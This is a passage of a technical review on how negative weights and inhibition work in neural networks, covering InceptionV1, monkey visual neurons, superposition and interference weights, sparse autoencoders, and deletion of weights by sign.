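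Hamblin and colleagues present an atlas of this kind for unit 9 of mixed3b. It shows on one map the combinations of excitation and inhibition that images produce in the unit, whereas a list of its top images would show only cases where excitation far exceeds inhibition. This helps a reader of the weights see which of a unit's many negative weights act together, and what excitation they counteract. But an average can hide variety within a cell, and a combination that is rare in the sampled photographs may not get its own cell.

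### Neurons with a raised baseline

Searching for the lowest response works much better in the visual cortex. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke and Karantzas recorded neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4 while the monkeys looked at natural images. They trained a network to predict each neuron's response and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons that it predicted well. They then used the network's models of these neurons, called "digital twins", to screen 1.2 million photographs.

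Many of the neurons fired at a substantial rate while the monkey looked at a grey screen. One kind of feature raised a neuron's firing above this baseline and another kind pushed it below. The images that most suppressed a neuron resembled one another about as much as its preferred images did, so they weren't a random collection of images that had no effect on it. They usually weren't simple opposites of the preferred images. Features that excited one neuron often suppressed another.

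Gondur and colleagues found the same in V4 with different equipment. They also confirmed that the suppressing images lowered the response below its blank-screen level. People predicted the responses of the V4 models best when shown both exciting and suppressing reference images, unlike in the ResNet50 task.

The baseline explains much of the difference. In terms of a rectified unit, the response is

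$$\max(0,\ b + E - I).$$

With $b = 10$, an inhibition of 4 lowers the response from 10 to 6 even with no excitation, but with $b = -1$ it has no visible effect until the excitation exceeds 1. Franke and Karantzas' data include something close to the second case. For neurons that responded to only a few images and otherwise stayed near their baseline, the model could not predict which image would produce the lowest response, and the photograph it ranked last could produce almost any response.

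Gondur and colleagues used skewness to measure how lopsided the responses were. Skewness is near zero when a distribution has similar tails on both sides. The median skewness was 0.87 for their V4 neurons. In ResNet50 after rectification, the median rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle one and 4.43 in a late one. The lowest responses are therefore least informative for units in late layers.

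The contrast between brains and artificial networks is not strict, because an artificial unit with a large positive bias also has a raised baseline. The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a, which colour inhibits, may be an example. Searching for the images that most inhibit such a unit could be quite informative.

An image that excites and inhibits a unit at once can reveal inhibition even when the unit has no raised baseline, because the excitation lifts its activation to a level from which inhibition can lower it. Neuroscientists have long used this method to show that a neuron in V1 is inhibited by stripes at right angles to its preferred ones. They display both sets of stripes together and observe a weaker response than to the preferred stripes alone.

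A peer reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* pointed out that tuned suppression was already known, and that it remains unclear what the suppressing features have in common or how the suppression arises. The paper's models also predicted only about half of the recorded V4 neurons well enough to include them. Firing rates alone don't show whether a neuron fired less because an inhibitory connection became active or because an excitatory one became inactive, whereas in an artificial network one can look up the weight.

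### What attribution adds to a weight, and what it misses

Attribution shows whether a connection was in use on a given image and how strongly, which its weight alone can't show. If a unit never responds to the same photographs as the target's exciters, a connection with weight −2 from that unit will never supply the inhibition in a tense image, one that excites and inhibits the target at once. If a connection supplies the inhibition in many tense images, that is good evidence that it changes the target's output on real photographs.

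A connection's negative attribution to the pre-activation may overstate how much it lowered the unit's output, because inhibition can't lower the output below zero. To find the connection's effect on the output, one has to compare its attribution with how far above zero the pre-activation would be without it.

A more awkward limit is that attribution across several layers misses inhibition that succeeds completely. Suppose that a unit $M = \max(0, X - Y)$ feeds the target, and that $X$ is 3 and $Y$ is 5. Inhibition has silenced $M$, so its gradient is zero, and both $X$ and $Y$ have an attribution of zero to the target. If $Y$ were 2, the attributions would be +3 and −2, and the partial inhibition would be visible. To find complete inhibition, an investigator has to go back one layer at a time and examine the pre-activation of each unit in between.

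Integrated Gradients can recover some influence that a closed gate hides, because it also computes gradients at points along a path from the reference image, where the gate may be open. This requires many gradient calculations and makes the result depend on the path. Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ for small inputs and $3x_1 + x_2$ for large ones. The method attributes more of the output to the second input at (1.5, 1.5) and to the first at (4, 4), although the output is three times as sensitive to the first input at both points. They proved that no input attribution map can always be complete while depending only on how the network behaves near the image.

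An image that strongly excites and inhibits a unit at once does not prove that the network benefits from the inhibition. If a layer stores more features than it has units, an unrelated feature can accidentally activate some of the units that excite the target, and negative weights may exist to cancel this error. Hamblin and colleagues found that this interference produces the same pattern of large positive and large negative attributions as a real conflict between two features in the image.

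## Negative weights that compute and negative weights that cancel interference

Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. A negative weight from this unit could mean that either kind of curve inhibits the target, or that both do. Researchers call such units polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a pattern of activity over several units and letting the patterns overlap. This works as long as the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely present.

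Features interfere when one partly activates units that also serve another. A network can cancel some of this interference with negative weights, and we can then infer little from those weights about what is evidence against the target.

### A weight that exists only because units are scarce

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features. Fur activates unit 1, wheels activate unit 2, and grass activates both. A target unit in the next layer should respond only to fur. With a weight of +1 from unit 1 alone, it would also respond to grass, and no threshold can prevent this, because unit 1 has the same activation in both cases. Adding a weight of −1 from unit 2 cancels the response to grass.

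| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Target with +1 only | Target with +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| wheels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fur and wheels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The negative weight on unit 2 cancels interference from grass, but someone who had named the unit after wheels would read it as "wheels count against fur". With a third unit for grass, the target could detect fur from unit 1 alone, without a negative weight.

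The weight also makes the target miss fur whenever wheels are present. If each feature appears independently in 1% of images, the weight corrects an error in about one image in 100 and causes an error in one in 10,000. As features become more common, the weight causes more errors relative to the number it corrects, which is why superposition depends on sparsity.

It also depends on the features being roughly independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference reinforces the signal and needs no suppression. If grass nearly always came with fur, unit 1's response to grass would be useful evidence of fur. Many features in photographs are correlated, so overlap alone doesn't imply that a cancelling weight exists.

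Trained networks do learn cancelling weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), part of the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic, describes small networks trained to output the absolute values of their inputs. Since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, a network with two hidden units per input needs only positive weights into its outputs. With fewer hidden units, some inputs have to share. In one arrangement that training found, a shared unit computes something like

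$$h = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2)$$

and has outgoing weights of ½ to the first output and 2 to the second. When $x_2 = -1$ and $x_1 = 0$, the second output correctly receives 1 and the first receives a stray ¼. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive nothing.

A second hidden unit removes this large error by strongly inhibiting the second output whenever $x_1$ is positive. If its contribution is −5, the output's sum is −1, which rectification turns into zero. Overshooting is harmless here, so the cancelling weight doesn't have to be precise. But computing the absolute value of $x_2$ doesn't itself require inhibition by $x_1$.

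### Absolute value and XOR in crowded networks

Hamblin and colleagues used the same task to see what cancellation looks like in signed attributions (activation times gradient). They trained networks with 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden units to compute the absolute values of six sparse inputs. They then switched on one input at a time, at +1 or −1, and measured how much excitation and inhibition each of the six outputs received from the hidden layer.

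With 12 hidden units, there was no inhibition, and each input excited its own output without affecting the other five. With fewer hidden units, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Excitation exceeded inhibition only for the correct output, so the networks still gave roughly the right answers when one input was active. Their errors grew as more inputs became active at once.

Absolute value needs no inhibition of the outputs, so any that appears must come from the crowding. By contrast, a network can't compute XOR without a negative weight somewhere. Hamblin and colleagues trained similar networks on six separate pairs of inputs, with one XOR output per pair. With 12 hidden units, switching on both inputs in a pair excited and inhibited that pair's output at the same time. The excitation came from a unit that acted as "or" and the inhibition from one that acted as "and", much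 as in the three-unit XOR network described earlier. The other five outputs received neither.

With fewer hidden units, the XOR networks also showed strong excitation and inhibition between unrelated pairs. We can distinguish this inhibition from the useful kind in these toy networks because we know which inputs each output should depend on, but no one knows this for a unit in InceptionV1.

The clean result for XOR also depends on which solution training finds. In the alternative network from earlier, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, both hidden units output 0 when both inputs are 1, so attributions measured at that layer would show no inhibition.

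Some apparent cases of computing in superposition have another cause. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a toy network that seemed to compute 100 rectified functions with 50 units. The network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels, and it disappeared when the mixing was removed. Hamblin and colleagues trained on the functions themselves, so this fault shouldn't affect their networks. But a network with fewer units than functions isn't necessarily computing all of them.

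### Images that affect many units of InceptionV1

If a photograph contains a feature whose pattern overlaps with many others, it should excite and inhibit many units in the next layer, whatever those units detect. Hamblin and colleagues looked for this in InceptionV1. They picked 20 random units in each of several layers, chose a set of images for each unit, and measured how much the sets overlapped with

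$$U = \frac{\text{number of distinct images in all the sets}}{n\,m},$$

where $n$ is the number of units and $m$ the number of images per unit. With 20 units and 100 images each, $U$ is 1 if all 2,000 images are different and 0.05 if every unit has the same 100.

When they chose the images that activated each unit most, $U$ stayed close to 1 in every layer. When they chose the images with the largest total attributions from the preceding layer, counting both excitation and inhibition, $U$ fell substantially in the deeper layers. So different deep units respond to different images, but the same images strongly excite and inhibit many of them. Directions found by clustering the layer's activations showed the same decline.

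The decline was smaller when the total was the square root of the summed squares instead of the sum of the sizes. This fits the superposition account, because the plain sum gives more weight to activity spread over many units.

Some images ranked in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. Most showed one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. A cluttered photograph could affect many units by containing many features, but most of these images were not cluttered, so Hamblin and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer stores the one thing shown in superposition.

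A simpler possible explanation is that a few images produce unusually strong activity overall. Doubling every activation in the source layer also doubles every attribution (as long as the gates between the layers stay the same), so these images could top the list for many units without any superposition. Dividing each image's attributions by the overall size of its activations would test this. Even without this test, the measure shows that large opposing attributions in deep layers are often not specific to the unit under study, so they should be interpreted with care.

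### Interference between correctly named features

Working with features instead of units solves only part of the problem. In the example with fur, the known feature directions are (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for wheels and (1, 1) for grass. The dot product of each direction with the target's weights (+1, −1) gives that feature's weight to the target, which is +1 for fur, −1 for wheels and 0 for grass. This removes the grass problem, but the weight from wheels is as large in magnitude as the one from fur and has no purpose.

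Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such a connection an interference weight. If two layers store their features in superposition, the weights between those features must overlap too, so finding the correct features doesn't remove the interference. They offer two definitions. The first compares each weight with the ideal weight the network would have if it had enough space. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the network's loss.

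The weight of −1 from wheels is interference by both definitions, because its ideal value is 0 and removing it alone would correct the one wrong row of the table. But it cannot be removed alone from the real network, because setting unit 2's weight to zero would also change grass's weight from 0 to +1 and bring back the larger error. The negative weight between the units is therefore useful, even though it creates a harmful negative weight between the features.

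Olah and colleagues could recognise interference in their simplest toy network, which had 100 features in 20 dimensions, by training it twice from different random starting points. The real weights were positive both times, while the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. Interference was harder to recognise in a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, because the real and interference weights overlapped in size. The researchers had to search for settings that produced this overlap, and they present the whole note as preliminary, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how often.

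In a further variant, two groups of features never appeared together, and the weights between the groups included very large negative values. Training does little to prevent this, because a source that is never active when the target should be can inhibit the target without increasing the loss. Some of the strongest negative weights in a network may therefore connect features that never appear together.

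*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains a ranking of weights by importance and tests it on the second toy network's 16,384 feature-to-feature weights. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the complete network, because the ranking put the harmful weights last. The other methods were much worse at sorting the interference weights.

### Effective and helpful weights in a language model

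*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the second definition to a one-layer network with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. Writing out the network's connections between word fragments, positions, learned features and predicted fragments gives about 331 million weights. The study scores these weights in two ways.

A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to output $j$, which the model gives probability $p_j$, it is approximately

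$$\tfrac12\,w^2\ \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. A large weight can be ineffective if its output is implausible whenever its source is active. With $s = 1$, a weight of 4 to an output with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to an output with probability 0.5 has 0.125.

A weight's *helpfulness* is how much the loss rises, on average, when we remove the weight. It is positive if the weight helps and negative if it hurts. Measuring it takes a lot of text, because most weights help in some places and hurt in others.

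Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and roughly 40% were harmful, though many of the harmful ones were too close to zero to be sure of. Most of the harmful weights did little damage. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones, and the most effective weights in each family of connections were helpful.

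Removing the least effective weights cost little at first:

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The complete model's loss is 3.38 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with 8.32 for random guessing. Removing weights in order of size instead gave far worse results. Even so, the 15% that remain are still about 50 million weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters, and pruning to 1% badly damaged its predictions.

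The same model contains negative weights that plainly compute something. One feature is active on line breaks in program code. Earlier words excite it by similar amounts whether the current fragment is a line break or another kind of blank space. Strong negative weights from those other blank spaces raise the excitation it needs, which keeps it inactive on them. These weights are among its most effective and helpful incoming weights.

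Gradient attributions miss inhibition that switches a feature off completely, so the study recalculates the feature's activation without the weight and takes the difference.

These results all come from text, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to image classifiers. The geometric step still holds. If features overlap in a layer, the weights that read one of them also respond to others, whether the features represent fur or word fragments. The effectiveness formula also applies to the last step of InceptionV1, from averaged activations to class probabilities. Using it in earlier layers would first require a good list of features.

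### Reading witnesses from the signs

In small networks, the signs of the weights can be enough to recover what the network computes. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output on a logical formula that is true if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs are on. They call hidden units with a positive weight to the output positive witnesses, and those with a negative weight negative witnesses.

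Inputs 3 and 11 form a pair, and both have positive weights to the same six positive witnesses. Each witness has a negative bias, so it is strongly active only when both inputs are on. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, but both have positive weights to two of these six witnesses, so turning on inputs 3 and 4 produces a weak false signal. Hidden unit 3, a negative witness, cancels this false signal because it has positive weights from both inputs. It doesn't cancel the true signal from inputs 3 and 11, because its weights from those two inputs have opposite signs.

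This negative weight both cancels interference and computes. It corrects an error caused by overlapping patterns, and the unit behind it detects a relevant condition, an input that is on without its partner.

The network had twice as many hidden units as pairs, so it could have given each pair its own unit, but it mixed them. Adler and colleagues suggest that mixed solutions greatly outnumber clean ones, which makes training more likely to find them. Hamblin and colleagues kept the best of 1,000 training runs for each of their toy networks, whereas an ordinary image classifier usually comes from a single run. This selection may partly explain why their uncrowded networks were so clean.

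With enough training data, Adler and colleagues could almost always recover the pairs from the first-layer weights alone. For each input, they looked for the other input whose weights were closest in absolute value. They had to ignore the signs because paired inputs have weights of opposite sign at the negative witnesses.

They also found that the share of negative witnesses depends on the proportion of true examples in training. With equal numbers of true and false examples, about half the hidden units were negative witnesses, but with 90% true examples there were very few. So the balance of signs in a network may partly reflect its training set. These networks were fully connected, and although one task imitated vision in one dimension, the study did not test convolutional networks on photographs.

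### Training with few weights

Another approach is to leave a network little room for interference. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a feature over many other units, or cancel the resulting overlap with many small negative weights.

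On 20 simple tasks, the parts of the network needed for a task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One model needed only nine connections to choose the right closing quotation mark. One of its units is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. A negative weight from that unit therefore favours whatever goes with single quotation marks. Even in this small circuit, the weight's sign doesn't mean inhibition in the sense used for InceptionV1.

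The explanations helped predict the model's behaviour. One circuit averages over the text to measure how deeply lists are nested, so Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes, which happened. The main drawback is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. A later replication, cited in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found that small, readable circuits of this kind can still misrepresent what the model does. Gao and colleagues tested only language models.

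*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) changes the activation function of small convolutional image models to try to limit interference in their bottlenecks. It doesn't aim to eliminate interference, because it predicts that doing so would reduce performance to the level of a linear network.

### Dictionaries of features for InceptionV1

Sparse autoencoders don't change the original network, and researchers have applied them to InceptionV1. When Gorton trained one on mixed3b, the double-curve unit 359 split mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew. A reader can therefore replace one ambiguous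 weight from unit 359 with separate weights from the two single-curve features.

The features often span more than one branch of an Inception module. Gorton's most concentrated features in mixed3b had about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and many were spread more widely. A weight into such a feature combines filters of different sizes, so a picture of one branch's weights shows only part of the connection.

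Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the work to mixed4a through mixed4e, with 32 features active at a time. In one circuit, mixed4b features for animals facing left and right both feed a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which feeds mixed4d features for white fur and dogs' legs. Neither Gorton nor Bozoukov measured whether the negative weights between their features were helpful. The method also works on newer convolutional networks. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to the last stage of a ConvNeXt trained to identify aircraft.

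A longer list may still divide the network in the wrong places. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that InceptionV1's curve detectors, including Gorton's additional ones, are all parts of one continuous feature. They replaced single directions with blocks of up to 16 directions that switch on together. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and its activity traced a closed loop as the curve turned through 360 degrees. Components that go round once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, respectively.

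On this view, inhibition between opposed curves comes from the same positive weight as excitation between matching ones. In the largest component, a curve at an angle $\theta$ to the target's preferred one corresponds to the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A target that reads the first coordinate with a weight of +1 therefore receives +1 from a matching curve, 0 from one at right angles and −1 from an opposed one. The excitation and inhibition look like separate connections only when one divides the loop into ten detectors.

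## Removing weights by sign

One experiment is to delete all the negative weights into a unit, or all the positive ones, and see how the unit's preferred image changes. This is cruder than sorting the negative weights into those that compute something and those that cancel interference, but nobody can yet do that for a unit in InceptionV1. Deletion tests whether a set of connections is necessary, whereas the hand-written curve circuit tested whether the connections people could explain were enough to produce a behaviour.

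Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce ran this experiment on image classifiers and on models of monkey neurons. They conclude that positive weights represent objects and negative weights represent their context.

### The Dale index

Dale's law, a rule of thumb in neuroscience, holds that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Artificial networks have no such rule, so one channel can excite one unit and inhibit the next. To measure how close a channel comes to obeying the law, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce define its Dale index as

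$$D = \max(p_+,\ p_-),$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of its outgoing weights that are positive and negative. The index is 0.5 for an even split and 1 if all the weights have the same sign.

The index starts near 0.5 in a network with random weights and rises during training. It is higher in deeper layers, and higher in VGG networks with batch normalisation than in those without. Among networks trained on ImageNet, those with a higher average index in the output layer classified more accurately.

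An earlier model fitted to brain recordings showed a similar consistency. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) describes each neuron as a weighted combination of 16 shared features. For 11 of the 16, more than 90% of the non-zero weights had the same sign across neurons.

The correlation with accuracy doesn't show that consistent signs help a network, since more accurate networks also differ in depth and training. Cornford et al. (2021), in *Learning to Live with Dale's Principle*, forced networks to have separate excitatory and inhibitory units and found that these networks could learn as well as ordinary ones. Obeying the law therefore needn't impair learning, but this result isn't evidence that it helps.

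There is a further problem in the output layer, where the sign of a weight is partly a matter of convention. Adding the same constant to all of a channel's outgoing weights raises every class score by the same amount on any given image. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the class probabilities stay the same. Take a channel with weights to four classes:

| Constant added | Outgoing weights | Dale index | Majority sign |
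|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3, −1, −1, −1 | 0.75 | negative |
| 2 | +5, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | positive |

Both versions give identical answers, but a reader would call the first channel mainly inhibitory and the second purely excitatory.

Training tends to settle on the first version. The slopes of the usual classifier loss with respect to the class scores add up to zero, so ordinary gradient descent never changes the sum of a channel's outgoing weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then pulls that sum towards zero. A channel that strongly supports a few of the 1,000 classes must therefore have negative weights to many of the others, and its Dale index can rise just because it has become more specialised. This may explain some of the link with accuracy. It applies only to weights that feed a softmax directly, so it doesn't explain the sign consistency of earlier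 layers.

### Deleting weights in graded amounts

To delete weights of one sign gradually, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce sort them from largest to smallest in absolute value. For a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, they delete the first $k$ weights, where $k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}|w_i| \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{i}|w_i|.$$

If the positive weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, then $\alpha = 0.4$ deletes the first, $\alpha = 0.7$ deletes the first two and $\alpha = 1$ deletes them all. The main tests used output units for 100 ImageNet classes in each network. These units have roughly as many positive as negative incoming weights, so a difference in the number of weights can't explain the results. But equal values of $\alpha$ may have different effects, because a weight's contribution also depends on how active its source is.

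After each deletion, they searched for the image that the unit now preferred. Ordinary feature visualisation follows gradients, which nobody can compute for a living neuron, so they chose a method that works on both network units and living neurons. A generator network turns a list of numbers into an image. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES tests many lists and shifts its next attempts towards those whose images produced the strongest responses. They ran 20 searches for each unit and condition. They used two generators, one better at textures and objects and the other at photorealistic objects.

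Several image classifiers then judged how similar the new images were to the originals, and an object detector, YOLOv7, scored how clearly each one contained an object. The two deletions had very different effects:

| Measure | Positive weights deleted | Negative weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| similarity to the original images | falls sharply | falls slightly |
| object detector's score | falls a lot | hardly changes |
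| highest activation the search reaches | much lower | slightly higher |
| what changes most | object structure, low spatial frequencies | background, colour, fine texture |

In intermediate layers, source channels with mostly positive outgoing weights tended to respond to compact parts of objects, such as eyes and snouts, and those with mostly negative ones to spread-out backgrounds, such as sky and grass. In AlexNet's first layer, the positive channels detected fine black-and-white edges and the negative ones broad patches of colour, so the link between positive weights and low spatial frequencies is reversed in that layer.

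The separation also appeared in networks trained without labels, though it was slightly weaker. It was clearer in adversarially robust networks, which are trained to resist small image changes designed to fool them. Deleting the negative weights of a robust ResNet50 often turned the backgrounds of its preferred images white.

Deleting weights also changed the preferred images more in more robust networks. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the rank correlation between a network's robustness and the change in similarity was −0.51 for positive weights and −0.52 for negative ones. Because these correlations are almost equal, they show that robust networks are more sensitive to both deletions, but not that the effects of the two deletions differ more in those networks. The white backgrounds are better evidence for a sharper division between positive and negative weights.

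### How much follows from arithmetic

The unequal effects come partly from the design of the experiment. With rectified inputs, a unit's sum is $z = b + E - I$, where $b$ is the bias and the excitation $E$ and the inhibition $I$ are never negative. Deleting all the positive weights leaves $b - I$, which is at most $b$. Any image that makes $I$ zero reaches that maximum, possibly even a plain grey square, so the object has to disappear from the preferred image whatever the network has learned.

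Deleting all the negative weights leaves $b + E$. Let $x$ be the best image before the deletion and $x'$ the best one afterwards. Then $E(x') \ge E(x)$. But $x$ was at least as good as $x'$ while the inhibition was in place, so $E(x') - I(x') \le E(x) - I(x)$. Together these give

$$I(x') - I(x)\ \ge\ E(x') - E(x)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The new image contains at least as much of what used to inhibit the unit as the old image does. With the original weights, any gain in excitation would have come with at least as much added inhibition. If no image produces more excitation than the old one, the old one is still among the best.

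In the worked example, the target has weights of +1 for A and −0.5 for B and a bias of −1. If A can reach 3 and B can reach 4, the best images are:

| Weights kept | Best image | Target's sum |
|---|---|---|
| both | A = 3, B = 0 | 2 |
| A only | A = 3, any B | 2 |
| B only | any A, B = 0 | −1 |

This holds whatever A and B detect. Even if B detected a rival object, deleting its weight would leave A in place and let everything else in the picture vary. "Background" is a natural name for whatever varies while the main object stays fixed.

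The arithmetic doesn't predict that channels with mostly negative outgoing weights would respond to sky and grass, a finding that doesn't depend on deleting weights. It also doesn't predict the white backgrounds in robust networks. These may appear because the original backgrounds helped keep inhibitors inactive, and the search stopped filling in the background once the inhibitors had no effect.

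#### The control with tanh

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce repeated the experiment on networks that use tanh instead of rectification. In these networks, the two deletions changed the preferred images by similar amounts, and the division between object and background disappeared.

We would expect this result whether or not a tanh network divides its features. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of the unit leaves the network's function unchanged. Whether a hidden unit has mostly positive or mostly negative outgoing weights is therefore arbitrary. Even if such a network used half its units only for objects and the other half only for backgrounds, each half could still have a mixture of signs, so deleting weights by sign would damage both.

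The control therefore confirms that a weight's sign has a stable meaning only when its inputs are rectified, as the sign rule implies. It can't show how much of the difference in a rectified network comes from learning, because changing to tanh also removes the built-in asymmetry. A rectified network with random weights would be a better comparison, since it has the same asymmetry but has learned nothing. Another option is to test the deletions on photographs that both strongly excite and strongly inhibit the unit, because an optimised image tends to evoke little of the inhibition under study.

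### Recordings from monkeys

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce applied the same procedure to models of living neurons. They recorded from three areas of the monkey visual cortex (V1, V4 and IT, from early to late processing). They used regression to predict each neuron's firing rate from the 4,096 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer, then deleted positive or negative weights from the resulting models.

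Across 59 models, deleting the positive weights lowered the predicted response to the optimised images, and the monkeys' neurons also fired less when shown those images. Deleting the negative weights made little difference to either. But models with only positive weights predicted responses less accurately, both for the images used for fitting and for new ones.

The weights in these models are regression coefficients, not synapses. With 4,096 inputs and only 160 images, many sets of weights fit the recordings equally well, and the regression method picks one of them. A negative coefficient may also serve only to cancel noise, as Haufe and colleagues warned. An image designed for a model without positive weights need not contain anything that excites the neuron, so a weak response to it is unsurprising.

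In another experiment, which didn't depend on the weights, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce cleared the background around a neuron's preferred feature, and the neuron fired more. Losing an excitatory input would have made it fire less, so the background must have been suppressing the response. But the suppression could have been by division, as in a normalisation layer, rather than by subtraction.

Suppression in the monkey brain can also come from specific images rather than a vague background, as it did in the V4 neurons described earlier. Gondur and colleagues suggest that encoding these images as well as the preferred ones roughly doubles what the population can select for. If so, the suppressing features are part of what such a neuron signals.

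### Background in channels of both signs

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) turns the signals in chosen channels back into a picture. Shu reports that the picture from channels with positive weights to the class and the picture from channels with negative weights each contained both the object and its background. When the two were added with their signs, most of the background cancelled and the object remained. This is evidence against a clean split in which positive weights carry only objects and negative weights carry only backgrounds. Under such a split, a change to the background should reach a class score mainly through the negative weights.

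Pictures of this kind can mislead. A follow-up paper, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026), gives a counterexample. A unit that outputs only the length of its input vector, $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert$, discards all information about what the image shows. Yet its gradient is proportional to $\mathbf{x}$, so tracing the unit back to the pixels gives a perfect copy of the image. Shu therefore uses the pictures only to suggest hypotheses, and tests them by changing images and measuring the effects inside the network.

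One of these tests examines how widely a network spreads information about the background. Shu faintly altered the background texture of 1,024 bird photographs, leaving the birds untouched, and divided the channels of a late ResNet-18 layer into four fixed blocks. Shu then estimated the layer's response from each block and, separately, from the other three blocks together. The cosine similarity between the two estimates was 0.56 to 0.60 higher for the same photograph than for different photographs with the same change, so information about the background is not confined to one block. This division does not take account of the signs of outgoing weights, so comparing the signs requires a separate measure.

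#### The interference ratio

Suppose a change to an image alters a class score through several groups of channels, and group $m$ contributes $t_m$. For the final layer of ResNet-18, $t_m$ is the sum of each channel's weight times the change in its average activation. The interference ratio is

$$R = \frac{\big(\sum_m t_m\big)^2}{\sum_m t_m^2}.$$

The ratio is above 1 if the groups reinforce one another overall and below 1 if they cancel. If each contribution had a random sign, it would average exactly 1. With two groups, it ranges from 0 to 2:

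| Change through positive weights | Change through negative weights | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | 0.08 |
| +3 | 0 | 1 |
| +3 | +2 | 1.92 |

A negative weight can contribute a positive change here, because a channel's activation can fall even though it can't be negative. If a change to the background makes channels in both groups more active, their contributions cancel. If damage to the object makes its exciters less active and its inhibitors more active, both effects lower the class score and $R$ is above 1.

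Shu measured this in a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of cats and dogs. For each original photograph, Shu took the class the network ranked highest and used the signs of the 512 weights to that class to form the two groups. Shu made four changes to each photograph inside the animal's outline and four outside it, using content from other photographs.

| Photographs | $R$ for background changes | Share with $R$ below 1 | $R$ for changes to the animal |
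|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.858 | 63% | 1.122 |
| 444 | 0.906 | 60% | 1.089 |

The 95% intervals exclude 1 in all four cases. Measuring the top class's lead over the runner-up, instead of the top score, gave a similar background ratio of 0.879 on the larger set.

The two groups do cancel each other's effects, but only modestly. On a single photograph, a ratio of 0.906 would mean that the weaker group undid about 5% of the stronger group's effect. Four in ten photographs showed no cancellation. An average near 1 could also occur when one group produces almost all of the effect, as the middle row of the first table shows, so these ratios alone can't rule out Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce's division. Ruling it out would require the separate sizes of the two contributions.

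A comparison with random groupings gives a clearer result. Shu used the same 512 contributions but divided the channels at random into two groups of the original sizes. The ratio for background changes was then 0.792 higher on average, at about 1.7. Random groups mostly act in the same direction, and only a division by sign separates the channels that oppose each other.

#### The choice of groups

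Treating every channel as its own group gives an average ratio of 9.263 for the same background changes. So the channels reinforce one another overall, although the two sign groups partly cancel. A small example shows how both can be true. If three channels with positive weights contribute +3 each and one with a negative weight contributes −1, then

$$R_{\text{channels}} = \frac{8^2}{9+9+9+1} = 2.29, \qquad R_{\text{signs}} = \frac{8^2}{9^2+1^2} = 0.78.$$

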